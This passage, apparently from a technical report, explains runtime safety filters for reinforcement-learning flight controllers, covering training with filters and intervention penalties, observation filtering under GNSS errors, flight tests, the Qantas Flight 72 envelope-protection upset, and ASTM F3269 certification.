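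The filter can also bring the aircraft into states that were missing from the policy's training. For example, a policy that learned to fly past pillars at full speed may never have hovered beside one. If the filter stops the drone there, the policy's next command is unreliable. The drone stays safe, but the result may be deadlock or chatter.

*Safety Filtering While Training* measured this performance loss on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly meant breaking them. A policy trained without the filter or any penalty scored 222 out of 250 when it flew without the filter and 200 when it flew with it.

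Miller and colleagues add that a filter attached after training doesn't guarantee the best reward and has to stay in place as long as the policy is in use. Their method leaves the policy unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to switch controllers. They change the reward so that an optimal switching rule with a score of zero or more is also safe. In most of their simulated scenarios, this let the untrusted controller fly significantly more of the time than existing methods.

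### How a policy comes to depend on the filter

The alternative is to train the policy with the filter in place. The policy then learns to fly the system it will control, and it rarely or never breaks a limit while learning, which matters if it trains on a physical drone.

However, the filter hides the policy's mistakes during training. With the drone 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the optimization-based filter with α = 1 per second turned a full-forward command of +5 m/s² into 0. It would also turn a command of +2 m/s² into 0 and pass a command of 0 unchanged. All three commands lead to the same next state and the same reward, so training does not favor the safe one. The policy may learn to command full forward and rely on the filter to brake, in which case the drone would hit the wall if the filter switched off.

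Engineers have two main ways to counter this:

- They can subtract a *penalty* from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. A fixed penalty treats +2 and +5 alike. A penalty proportional to the square of the correction would be 4 units for +2 and 25 for +5, so the policy also learns which command was worse.
- They can train on the *corrected command*, recording the filter's output as if the policy had chosen it. In the example, the software would record 0 instead of +5. The policy sees what the safe command achieved, but it gets no sign that its own command was unsafe.

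Training on the corrected command doesn't suit every learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns from the commands its current policy chose. *Safety Filtering While Training* says the software must therefore record the policy's own command. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from commands from other sources, such as the filter.

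### A comparison of 880 trained policies

Early claims for safe reinforcement learning were often unreliable. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate published comparisons and found that some gave the safe method easier starting states or tuned only that method's settings. When they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

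They then ran their own comparison, training 880 policies with PPO and SAC on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. They trained ten policies with different random seeds for each combination of settings, and tested each policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

In the docking tasks, the spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit fell as it approached. The next table gives the results for PPO in two dimensions with a region-based switching filter. The last column shows the average number of steps per run on which the filter intervened.

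| Training method | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 of 451 steps |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1 of 763 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 of 349 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1 of 710 |
| Filter, corrected command | 0% | 0% | 371 of 371 |

The penalty was only 0.001 per intervention, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, yet it cut interventions from 242 per run to about one.

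The policy trained with a filter and no penalty depended on the filter for safety, though not for docking. Without the filter, it docked almost as often but broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps.

The dependence was more obvious with a simulation-based switching filter. Policies trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the filter and 34% without it. For policies trained with the penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%, so the penalty reduced the dependence but did not remove it. In three dimensions, however, policies trained with the penalty docked in about 90% of runs both with and without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that whether a policy becomes dependent is partly a matter of chance, because policies trained the same way with different random seeds behaved differently.

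Training on the corrected command failed badly with PPO. On the pendulum task, the resulting policies lasted all 200 steps with the filter but only 65 on average without it. With SAC, the same method kept the pendulum up in both cases, which fits the distinction between on-policy algorithms like PPO and off-policy ones like SAC. The task designers had chosen the rewards for PPO, and SAC almost never docked the spacecraft under any method, so the study provides little evidence about SAC on harder tasks.

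If the policy can safely make mistakes in training, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training it without a filter and penalizing it for breaking limits. If it can't, they recommend training it with a filter and penalizing it when the filter intervenes. They also found that training with switching filters produced better policies than training with optimization-based ones. They attribute this to switching filters intervening only at the last moment, which lets the policy try more commands.

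### How large the penalty should be

The 2022 study left the size of the penalty to future work. *Safety Filtering While Training* tested it two years later on the figure-eight task, using PPO and a predictive safety filter. The researchers trained five policies per setting and penalized the squared size of each correction. They started every training run from a state the filter could keep safe.

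| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

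With a small penalty, the policy could barely do the task without the filter. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 eliminated the drop in performance when the filter was removed. It also made the commands smoother, but lowered the score by about 2%. That trade seems worthwhile for any aircraft whose filter can switch itself off, as Auto GCAS does when one of its blocking conditions applies. Policies trained with large penalties could do the task without the filter, but they still broke safety limits.

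The filter improved the final score modestly, by 2% over a policy trained with the best simple penalty for breaking limits. On a real quadrotor weighing a few dozen grams, training with the filter raised the score by 20% over training with no penalty, but by only 1.5% over training with a simple one. The stronger reason to train with the filter is its effect on broken limits, shown in the last column, because a broken limit that is harmless in the simulator may crash a physical drone.

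With the filter, each simulated training step took about five times as long, but the policy needed only 40% as many steps to reach a score of 200. The filter therefore roughly doubles the computing time for training in a simulator, but it reduces the flying time for training on a real drone.

A newer result supports keeping the filter in training. To reduce communication, the policies in *Learning When to Act* (2026) chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.281 to 0.222 s on a quadrotor and from 0.308 to 0.167 s on a cart balancing a pole, and made control less accurate on both. The test removed both together, so it can't separate their effects. The paper treats the filter as a safety floor that the policy can use, so some dependence on the filter is part of the design.

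### Correcting what the policy sees

A filter needs the aircraft's position. City buildings reflect and block satellite navigation signals, and attackers can jam or fake them. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, asked what a safety mechanism should do when reported positions may be wrong. It could change either the policy's commands or the positions the policy receives.

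The simulation had about 65 delivery drones flying at a time on crossing and merging routes. Each drone kept to its route and once a second chose to slow down, hold its speed or speed up, in steps of 2.6 m/s. The policy that made these choices was trained with PPO on accurate positions. Two drones coming within 100 m of each other counted as a near mid-air collision. The simulated navigation errors reached 60 m along each axis and 2 m/s in speed, and always made the traffic look safer than it was.

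Both mechanisms start by calculating the most dangerous situation consistent with the reported positions and speeds, given an assumed level of error. In effect, they treat each pair of drones as closer together and closing faster than reported. At the setting that worked best, this reduced the apparent separation by up to 84 m.

*Action filtering* then tests the policy's command with a barrier:

h = d² − 100² − c·d·w

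Here d is the worst-case separation in meters, w is the closing speed and c is a constant, usually 5 s. The filter predicts h one second ahead for each of the three commands. It accepts the commands that keep h at or above 80% of its present value and outputs the accepted command closest to the policy's choice.

*Observation filtering* gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds as if they were measurements. The drone then follows whatever command the policy gives, with no barrier condition applied to it.

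Action filtering made no measurable difference to safety. Observation filtering cut near mid-air collisions by 90% on average:

| Navigation error (share of maximum) | Near mid-air collisions per run, no filter | With observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

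With perfect navigation, observation filtering made the results worse, raising the rate from 0.02 to 0.08. A drone can create new dangers by reacting to ones that aren't there. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the increase is about six events and could be chance. But a more pessimistic setting also raised the rate above the unfiltered one, so the effect is probably real.

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to each mechanism's time horizon. Slowing down changes a drone's position by only 2.6 m in one second, but a drone that slows for four seconds and then holds its speed is 87 m farther back after ten seconds. The policy had learned sequences like this one. The barrier evaluates each second separately and uses only closing speed to account for what comes later, so its corrections could interrupt a sequence that was already working. When Zongo and Wei gave closing speed more weight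 by setting c to 20 s, action filtering became worse than no filter. Observation filtering, which lets the policy choose the sequence, was insensitive to c.

This is good evidence against that barrier, but not against action filters that look ahead. A filter that simulates a backup maneuver would check the whole recovery before accepting a command, and could repeat the check for the worst positions that the errors allow. Zongo and Wei didn't test such a filter, and they list Hamilton–Jacobi filters among the comparisons left to do.

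The barrier also did not protect the drones as a valid one should. The filter nearly always found a command that met its condition, yet the near collisions continued. When predicting, it changed only one drone's speed, although the others were changing theirs at the same time. It also started each second from a new faulty measurement, so it might not face the situation it had prepared for. It could make only coarse corrections because it had just three commands to choose from.

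A more basic limitation of observation filtering is that its safety depends entirely on the policy. An ordinary safety filter works with any command source, but if a random number generator chose the speeds, correcting its observations would achieve nothing. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that the method offers no certificate of its own, and suggest that action filtering may still be preferable where regulators require a proof. A designer could also use both, giving the policy corrected observations and checking its commands with a filter that looks ahead.

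### A collision-avoidance network in flight

Researchers have flown learned controllers behind filters on small drones. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), drones stood in for spacecraft while a filter limited their position and speed.

The best-documented test on a full-size aircraft used a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. Boeing trained a network to steer it around another aircraft and back to its route. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) report in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* that the network trained on about three years of simulated flying, then succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 random simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started too close together to avoid a conflict. The researchers still conclude that the system should not work alone and needs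 a safety layer.

The network's output became a list of 20 waypoints covering the next 400 seconds, which the aircraft's existing controller flew. Osipychev and colleagues chose this form partly because direct control commands from the network had caused oscillations. The list also lets a filter check the complete plan before the aircraft turns.

The live demonstration took place in 2021 near Moses Lake, Washington, and a paper on the flight test with runtime assurance followed in 2022. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, which supplied the runtime assurance, shows how the parts fitted together:

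1. The second aircraft broadcast its position, and a detection system raised an alert.
2. The network and a conventional backup planner each proposed an avoidance plan.
3. The runtime assurance software predicted the paths of both aircraft under each plan and assessed whether they would stay well clear of each other.
4. A selector chose one of the two plans and passed it on for the aircraft to fly.

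This is an automatic switching filter that works on whole plans. Collins also demonstrated it with an intentionally defective network, which tests the filter more directly than a network that is usually right. The talk doesn't include how many encounters the team flew or how often the selector rejected the network's plan, so it shows that the arrangement works in principle but not how often it fails.

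A later analysis used a program that searches a network's inputs for violations of a stated property, and it showed why the network needed supervision. Cofer reports that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction. But the program found cases in which the network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum permitted distance.

### Who protects the AI pilots on the X-62A

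The X-62A, the modified F-16 that a human flew in the Guardrails tests, has also flown under AI control. Its protection is partly automatic and partly human.

The automatic part is the system of safety trips. The Air Current reports that engineers first proved it in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine learning models. With that system in place, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to the AI's flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

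SpaceWar reports that four organizations flew different AI agents on the X-62A with a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes the same arrangement in tests where a Lockheed Martin agent evaded simulated missiles. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* says the agent flew the evasive maneuver without the pilot touching the stick.

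These flights provide limited evidence for collision-avoidance filters. The safety trips keep the aircraft within its operating limits, but an aircraft within those limits can still be heading straight for another. In the AI dogfights, the X-62A and a piloted F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake. The agents were also not all built purely with reinforcement learning. *Autonomy for the World*, a case study by Shield AI, one of the four developers, says the company used reinforcement learning "where appropriate".

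## What the guarantee depends on, and how filters are tested and certified

The proof that a safety filter works is about a model of the aircraft, and it applies to the real aircraft only if six premises hold. The table shows how each premise can fail for the drone that is 20 m from a wall and approaching it at 10 m/s. The drone can brake at 5 m/s², so it can stop with a 10 m margin.

| Premise | Example of a failure | Effect on the 10 m margin |
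|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the aircraft's motion | A tailwind adds 0.5 m/s² toward the wall | 1.1 m lost |
| The measured state is correct | The true speed is 10.5 m/s | 1 m lost |
| The obstacle data are correct | The map puts the wall 3 m too far away | 3 m lost |
| The filter acts in time | Braking starts 0.2 s late | 2 m lost |
| The controls are as strong as assumed | The drone brakes at only 4 m/s² | 2.5 m lost |
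| The aircraft starts inside the safe set | The filter comes on 8 m from the wall | The drone hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |

The drone loses 2 m to delay if it holds its speed for those 0.2 s. If the pilot keeps the stick full forward, the drone speeds up and loses 4.2 m. Sensors, computers and motors all add delay, and the distance lost grows with speed. A jet at 200 m/s covers 40 m in 0.2 s.

Gaps between measurements have the same effect. Katz and colleagues report that TCAS, the warning system on airliners, queries nearby aircraft once every five seconds or once a second, depending on the threat. Between queries, the system has to predict where those aircraft are.

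If the drone's brakes are weaker than the filter assumes, the proof fails because the safe set is no longer forward invariant. If the drone can brake at only 4 m/s², the margin that the filter calculates shrinks by 20 cm for every meter flown, even under full braking. The filter would still class the drone as just safe at 14.1 m/s and 20 m from the wall, but the drone would hit the wall at 6.3 m/s.

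The F-16's small load-factor overshoots came from a similar gap between the model and the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that building a more detailed model to close this gap can be exhausting, and that the result sometimes predicts worse than the simpler model.

Data about other aircraft also have errors. Transponders round the altitudes they report, and a receiver can only roughly estimate the direction a signal came from. Errors in this estimate persist from one measurement to the next, so averaging removes them slowly. Some gliders and ultralights carry no transponder, and a filter can't avoid an aircraft it has no data about.

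### What robustness costs

The simplest remedy is a buffer. Suppose the designers allow for four errors at once: the wall is 1 m closer than measured, the drone is 0.5 m/s faster than measured, braking starts 0.2 s late, and the drone brakes at only 4 m/s². At a measured 10 m/s, the drone may then need 16.9 m to stop instead of 10 m. The highest speed the filter can allow at 20 m from the wall drops from 14.1 m/s to about 11 m/s. A careful pilot flying at 10 m/s who planned to start braking fully 15 m from the wall would trigger the filter before then, causing a nuisance activation.

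A *robust control barrier function* builds the allowance into the barrier condition. Designers add a bounded disturbance w to the model and require the condition to hold for every w within those bounds. For example, w could represent wind that changes the drone's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction.

They also have to redefine the margin. Under the old definition, a drone with no margin left would keep losing margin in the worst wind even under full braking, so no command would satisfy the condition. Full braking in that wind amounts to 4.5 m/s², so the new margin is h = d − v²/9, or 8.9 m in the example. The limit on forward acceleration becomes

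u ≤ −5 + 4.5αh/v

With α = 1 per second, the filter now brakes at 1 m/s² in a state where the original filter let the drone coast.

The filter needs to check only the two bounds to cover every wind between them, because the effect of w is linear. With several disturbances at once, it checks the corners of the region that contains them.

Filters that simulate a recovery can replace the single predicted path with a reachable set. If wind can change the drone's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² either way, the drone stops after 9.1 to 11.1 m, and the filter requires the whole range to be clear. At 20 m/s, twice the speed, the range is 36.4 to 44.4 m, which is about four times as wide. Computers usually calculate a set somewhat larger than the true one, so the filter requires more clear space.

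These guarantees hold only while disturbances stay within the bound the designers chose. If they set it at 0.5 m/s² and a gust accelerates the drone at 1 m/s², the proof no longer applies. But with a bound high enough for any storm, the drone could hardly approach the wall.

A probabilistic guarantee avoids this choice by allowing a small chance of failure. Suppose errors in the measured distance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A 1.5 m buffer would be too small in about one check in 740, and a 3 m buffer in about one in a billion. But aviation targets are set per flight hour, and a filter that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If the drone spent all its time at the edge of its margin and the errors were independent, the 3 m buffer would fail about once in 28,000 hours.

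The larger problem is the assumed distribution of sensor errors. Engineers can measure ordinary sensor noise, but they have too little data to know how often an error of six standard deviations occurs. A broken sensor may also produce errors unrelated to its usual noise.

The sixth premise needs a different remedy, since a buffer can't help an aircraft that starts outside the safe set. Designers can make the filter responsible for safety only once the state is safe, and they can give it a backup for unsafe states. Hobbs and colleagues note that steering back toward the safe set may not be the best response when a collision is inevitable, and they point to a method that minimizes damage instead. For the drone that starts 8 m from the wall, full braking can't prevent the crash but reduces the impact energy by 80%.

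### Qantas Flight 72

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers and 12 crew from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its own protection system pushed the nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011) is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report on the event.

The A330's flight control computers include *envelope protection*, which overrides the pilots' commands when the aircraft approaches a flight limit. One function pushes the nose down if the angle of attack is high enough to risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Another counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed and high angle of attack. These functions act as safety filters for flight limits, but they don't check for obstacles.

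Three identical units supplied the angle of attack. Two minutes before the upset, one of them began sending false values in short spikes and marking them as valid. The computers had a defense against this, but ATSB found that it failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart:

1. At the first spike, the first unit's value differed sharply from the other two. The computers ignored the new readings and held the last good value, 2.3°, for 1.2 seconds.
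2. The spike ended in less than a second. A longer one would have made the computers reject the unit for the rest of the flight.
3. A second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. For one sample, the computers averaged the first two units' readings without comparing them with the third. The average of 50.6° and 2.3° was about 26°.
4. Both protections responded to this value. One moved the elevators by 4° and the other by 6°, so together they commanded 10° of nose-down elevator.

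For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not affect the pitch with their sidesticks. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

A second, less violent upset followed less than three minutes later, and the sidesticks had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first upset.

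The investigators concluded that the faulty unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. They found a software bug, electromagnetic interference and other triggers unlikely, but lacked the evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Airbus first gave crews a procedure for the failure and then redesigned the algorithm. The ATSB says false data from any single unit can no longer affect it. The unit's manufacturer also improved its self-test.

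A system that could only warn would have added one more false alarm to the many the crew were already receiving. The injuries happened because the protection could override the pilots. That ability also prevents real stalls, and the A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours with only this one upset of its kind. The accident is therefore a stronger reason to improve data checks than to remove the protection.

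### Catching bad data before it reaches the filter

An integrity monitor checks the filter's inputs and parts for faults. Simple monitors look for values outside a reasonable range or for a missing "heartbeat", a signal that a component sends regularly while it is working.

Flight 72 shows how a range check can fail. The A330's computers switched off the stall protection if the angle of attack they used was below −10° or above 30°. The false reading of 50.6° was outside this range, but the computers applied the check after averaging, and the average of 26° was within the range.

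Redundant sensors work best when they don't share a cause of error. For most measurements, the A330 used the middle of three values, which a single faulty sensor can't pull far from the truth. The middle value for angle of attack here would have been about 2.3°. Airbus didn't use the middle value for angle of attack because two of the three sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, those two could give similar wrong readings, and the middle value would be wrong too.

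The computers were redundant too. Each had two channels that calculated the same commands using software written by different teams, and if the results didn't match, another computer took over. One did so after the first upset, but it then commanded the second upset. Both teams had worked from the same flawed specification, so their programs had the same flaw.

A monitor can also compare different kinds of measurement. An airliner's angle of attack cannot jump by 48° in cruise while its load factor barely changes, so a monitor that compared the two could have rejected the spikes even without a second angle-of-attack sensor.

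Lockouts limit the harm when the computers accept bad data. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection acts only after the angle of attack has been too high for two seconds. The computers reject a unit after one second of false data, so spikes like these couldn't trigger the protection at that height. The other function works only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted, so it is off during a normal approach. In Airbus's simulations just above 500 feet, the false command made the aircraft lose less than 100 feet of altitude even if the crew did nothing.

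Like the blocking conditions in Auto GCAS, each lockout also delays or removes protection when the danger is real. How much designers should rely on lockouts depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with an elevator door, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person. A false alarm delays the elevator by only a few seconds, which is far less harmful than a false recovery in a fighter.

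### Who checks the checker

Engineers try to keep the filter simple enough to verify directly, because a second filter supervising the first would also need checking.

*Verification* means checking that a system was built to its requirements, and *validation* means checking that those requirements were right. The A330's computers worked as designed on Flight 72, so better verification against the same requirements would not have prevented the upset.

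A proof can establish that the safe set is forward invariant, but the onboard software may still contain an error. *Static analysis* examines the program without running it, for example to calculate every value that a variable could take. *Model checking* checks whether any state that a simplified model of the system can reach breaks a stated rule. It suits the logic around a filter, such as the conditions that decide whether a recovery may start. Ten on/off conditions have 1,024 combinations, and a model checker can cover them all in every order in which they can arise.

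These tools check only the rules that someone wrote down. Hobbs and colleagues quote a source that calls specification, the writing of those rules, "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in the field. A model checker might have found the A330's flaw if engineers had written a rule that no single unit could cause a pitch-down and had allowed any pattern of spikes in the model. In its reviews, safety assessment and tests in 1991 and 1992, Airbus did not fully consider frequent spikes.

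Large systems need *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which engineers verify each part separately under stated assumptions. For the drone, the position sensor might guarantee an error below 1 m. Under that assumption, the monitor guarantees a call for braking while at least 16.9 m remain. The motors guarantee braking of at least 4 m/s² within 0.2 s. Together these guarantees keep the drone from hitting the wall. If the sensor's error is 1 m or more, the argument fails even if the monitor and motors work perfectly.

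Simulation tests whether a complete design behaves as intended. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes software for comparing switching filters on the same tasks, such as following another aircraft or avoiding the ground. One filter in the paper predicts a single path, and another uses reachable sets that contain every possible path. The software records how close the aircraft came to danger, how long each decision took, how often the filter switched and how much of the time each controller was in charge.

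### Looking for hazards before the first flight

Some accidents happen even when every component works as designed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a planned flight test for such cases. In the test, a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader, while an optimization-based filter prevented collisions and enforced a geofence.

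The method starts with the losses to avoid and a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. For a filter that brakes a drone, the four possibilities are:

- The filter doesn't brake when the drone needs it.
- It brakes when it shouldn't, for example with another drone close behind.
- It brakes too early or too late.
- It stops braking too soon or continues for too long.

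For each case, the analysts work out how it could arise and write a requirement to prevent it. The causes can include human decisions and the way an organization works, which a proof about the aircraft's motion does not cover.

The planned test backed up the filter with a safety pilot and with safety trips like those on the X-62A. The trips would disconnect both the network and the filter. If a hard turn to avoid the leader exceeded a trip's limit, the trip would switch off the filter mid-maneuver. Only the pilot would then be left to prevent the collision, even though the filter and the trip had both worked as designed.

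Flight tests can add risk in stages. In the planned test, the leader could first be a computer simulation, then a simulator with a person at the controls, and finally a real aircraft. In the first two stages, the wingman would respond to a leader that wasn't in the air, so a mistake couldn't make them collide. An earlier program, Have Raider, carried Auto ACAS but only recorded when it would have acted, while the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. Such recordings show how often a filter would interfere, but they don't test the recovery.

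Flight testing is weak evidence about rare faults. If Flight 72's failure occurred once in 28 million hours, a 1,000-hour test program would have had about one chance in 28,000 of encountering it.

### What the industry standard requires

The current edition of ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, dates from 2021 and is still listed as active. It was written for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to aircraft with pilots.

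The standard calls the unverified source of commands the *complex function*. It can be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or a person. In the standard's ground-collision example, it is the pilot, because a license doesn't cover every way a person can fail.

ASTM divides the rest of the system into four parts:

| Part | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Check all data for consistency, and report their accuracy and delay |
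| Safety monitor | Detect that the aircraft is going to leave its safe state, and choose a recovery in time |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor, and pass on exactly one source of commands at all times |
| Recovery function | Have a command ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within its bounds |

The standard separates the bounds the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. The gap between them must allow for every delay, from the sensor's measurement to the end of the recovery.

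Designers must also work out the system's *coverage*, the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery can solve it. If the drone's sensor detects walls only within 30 m, braking at 5 m/s² can't guarantee that the drone stops before a wall at speeds above 17.3 m/s. At 20 m/s, the drone would be outside the system's coverage even if the monitor and the brakes both worked, and the standard doesn't allow anyone to rely on the system at that speed.

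The requirement for exactly one source of commands suits switching filters, but the output of a blended or optimization-based filter may match neither source. The standard lets designers adapt its architecture, so it doesn't exclude these filters, but their designers would have more to justify.

Chatter and false alarms come up only in the recommended practices, as does the advice not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

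Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decide whether to certify an aircraft, and following an industry standard isn't enough by itself. When ASTM wrote this edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

Regulators have long accepted automatic systems that override pilots. France certified the A330, which has such systems, in October 1993, and the FAA accepted that certification the same month. The newer question is whether a filter can replace evidence that the command source is safe.

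The rules that applied to the A330 set limits on how often a failure may happen, based on its severity. The limit of once in a billion flight hours applies to failures that could destroy the aircraft. Failures that could seriously injure a few people may happen up to once in 10 million hours. The ATSB placed Flight 72 in the second group. One case in 28 million hours was within that group's limit, so a filter can injure people and still meet its certification target.

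### Whether only the filter needs full verification

The logic of the proof holds for any command source, but in a real aircraft the filter also relies on sensors, maps, computers and actuators, each of which needs its own evidence. The command source may share some of these parts with the filter. For example, if a neural network runs on the same processor and uses up its computing time, the filter may act too late. ASTM recommends separating the parts to limit such effects.

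The quality of the command source also matters because no real filter works every time. Suppose a recovery fails once in 10,000 activations, and each failure causes a crash. If a policy triggers the filter once every 10 flight hours, the aircraft crashes about once every 100,000 hours. Reducing that to one crash every billion hours with the same filter would require a policy that triggers it only once every 100,000 hours.

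The filter's proof remains valid when engineers update the command source. But if the new version of the source triggers the filter three times as often, the crash rate triples, so engineers still have to measure how often each version triggers it.
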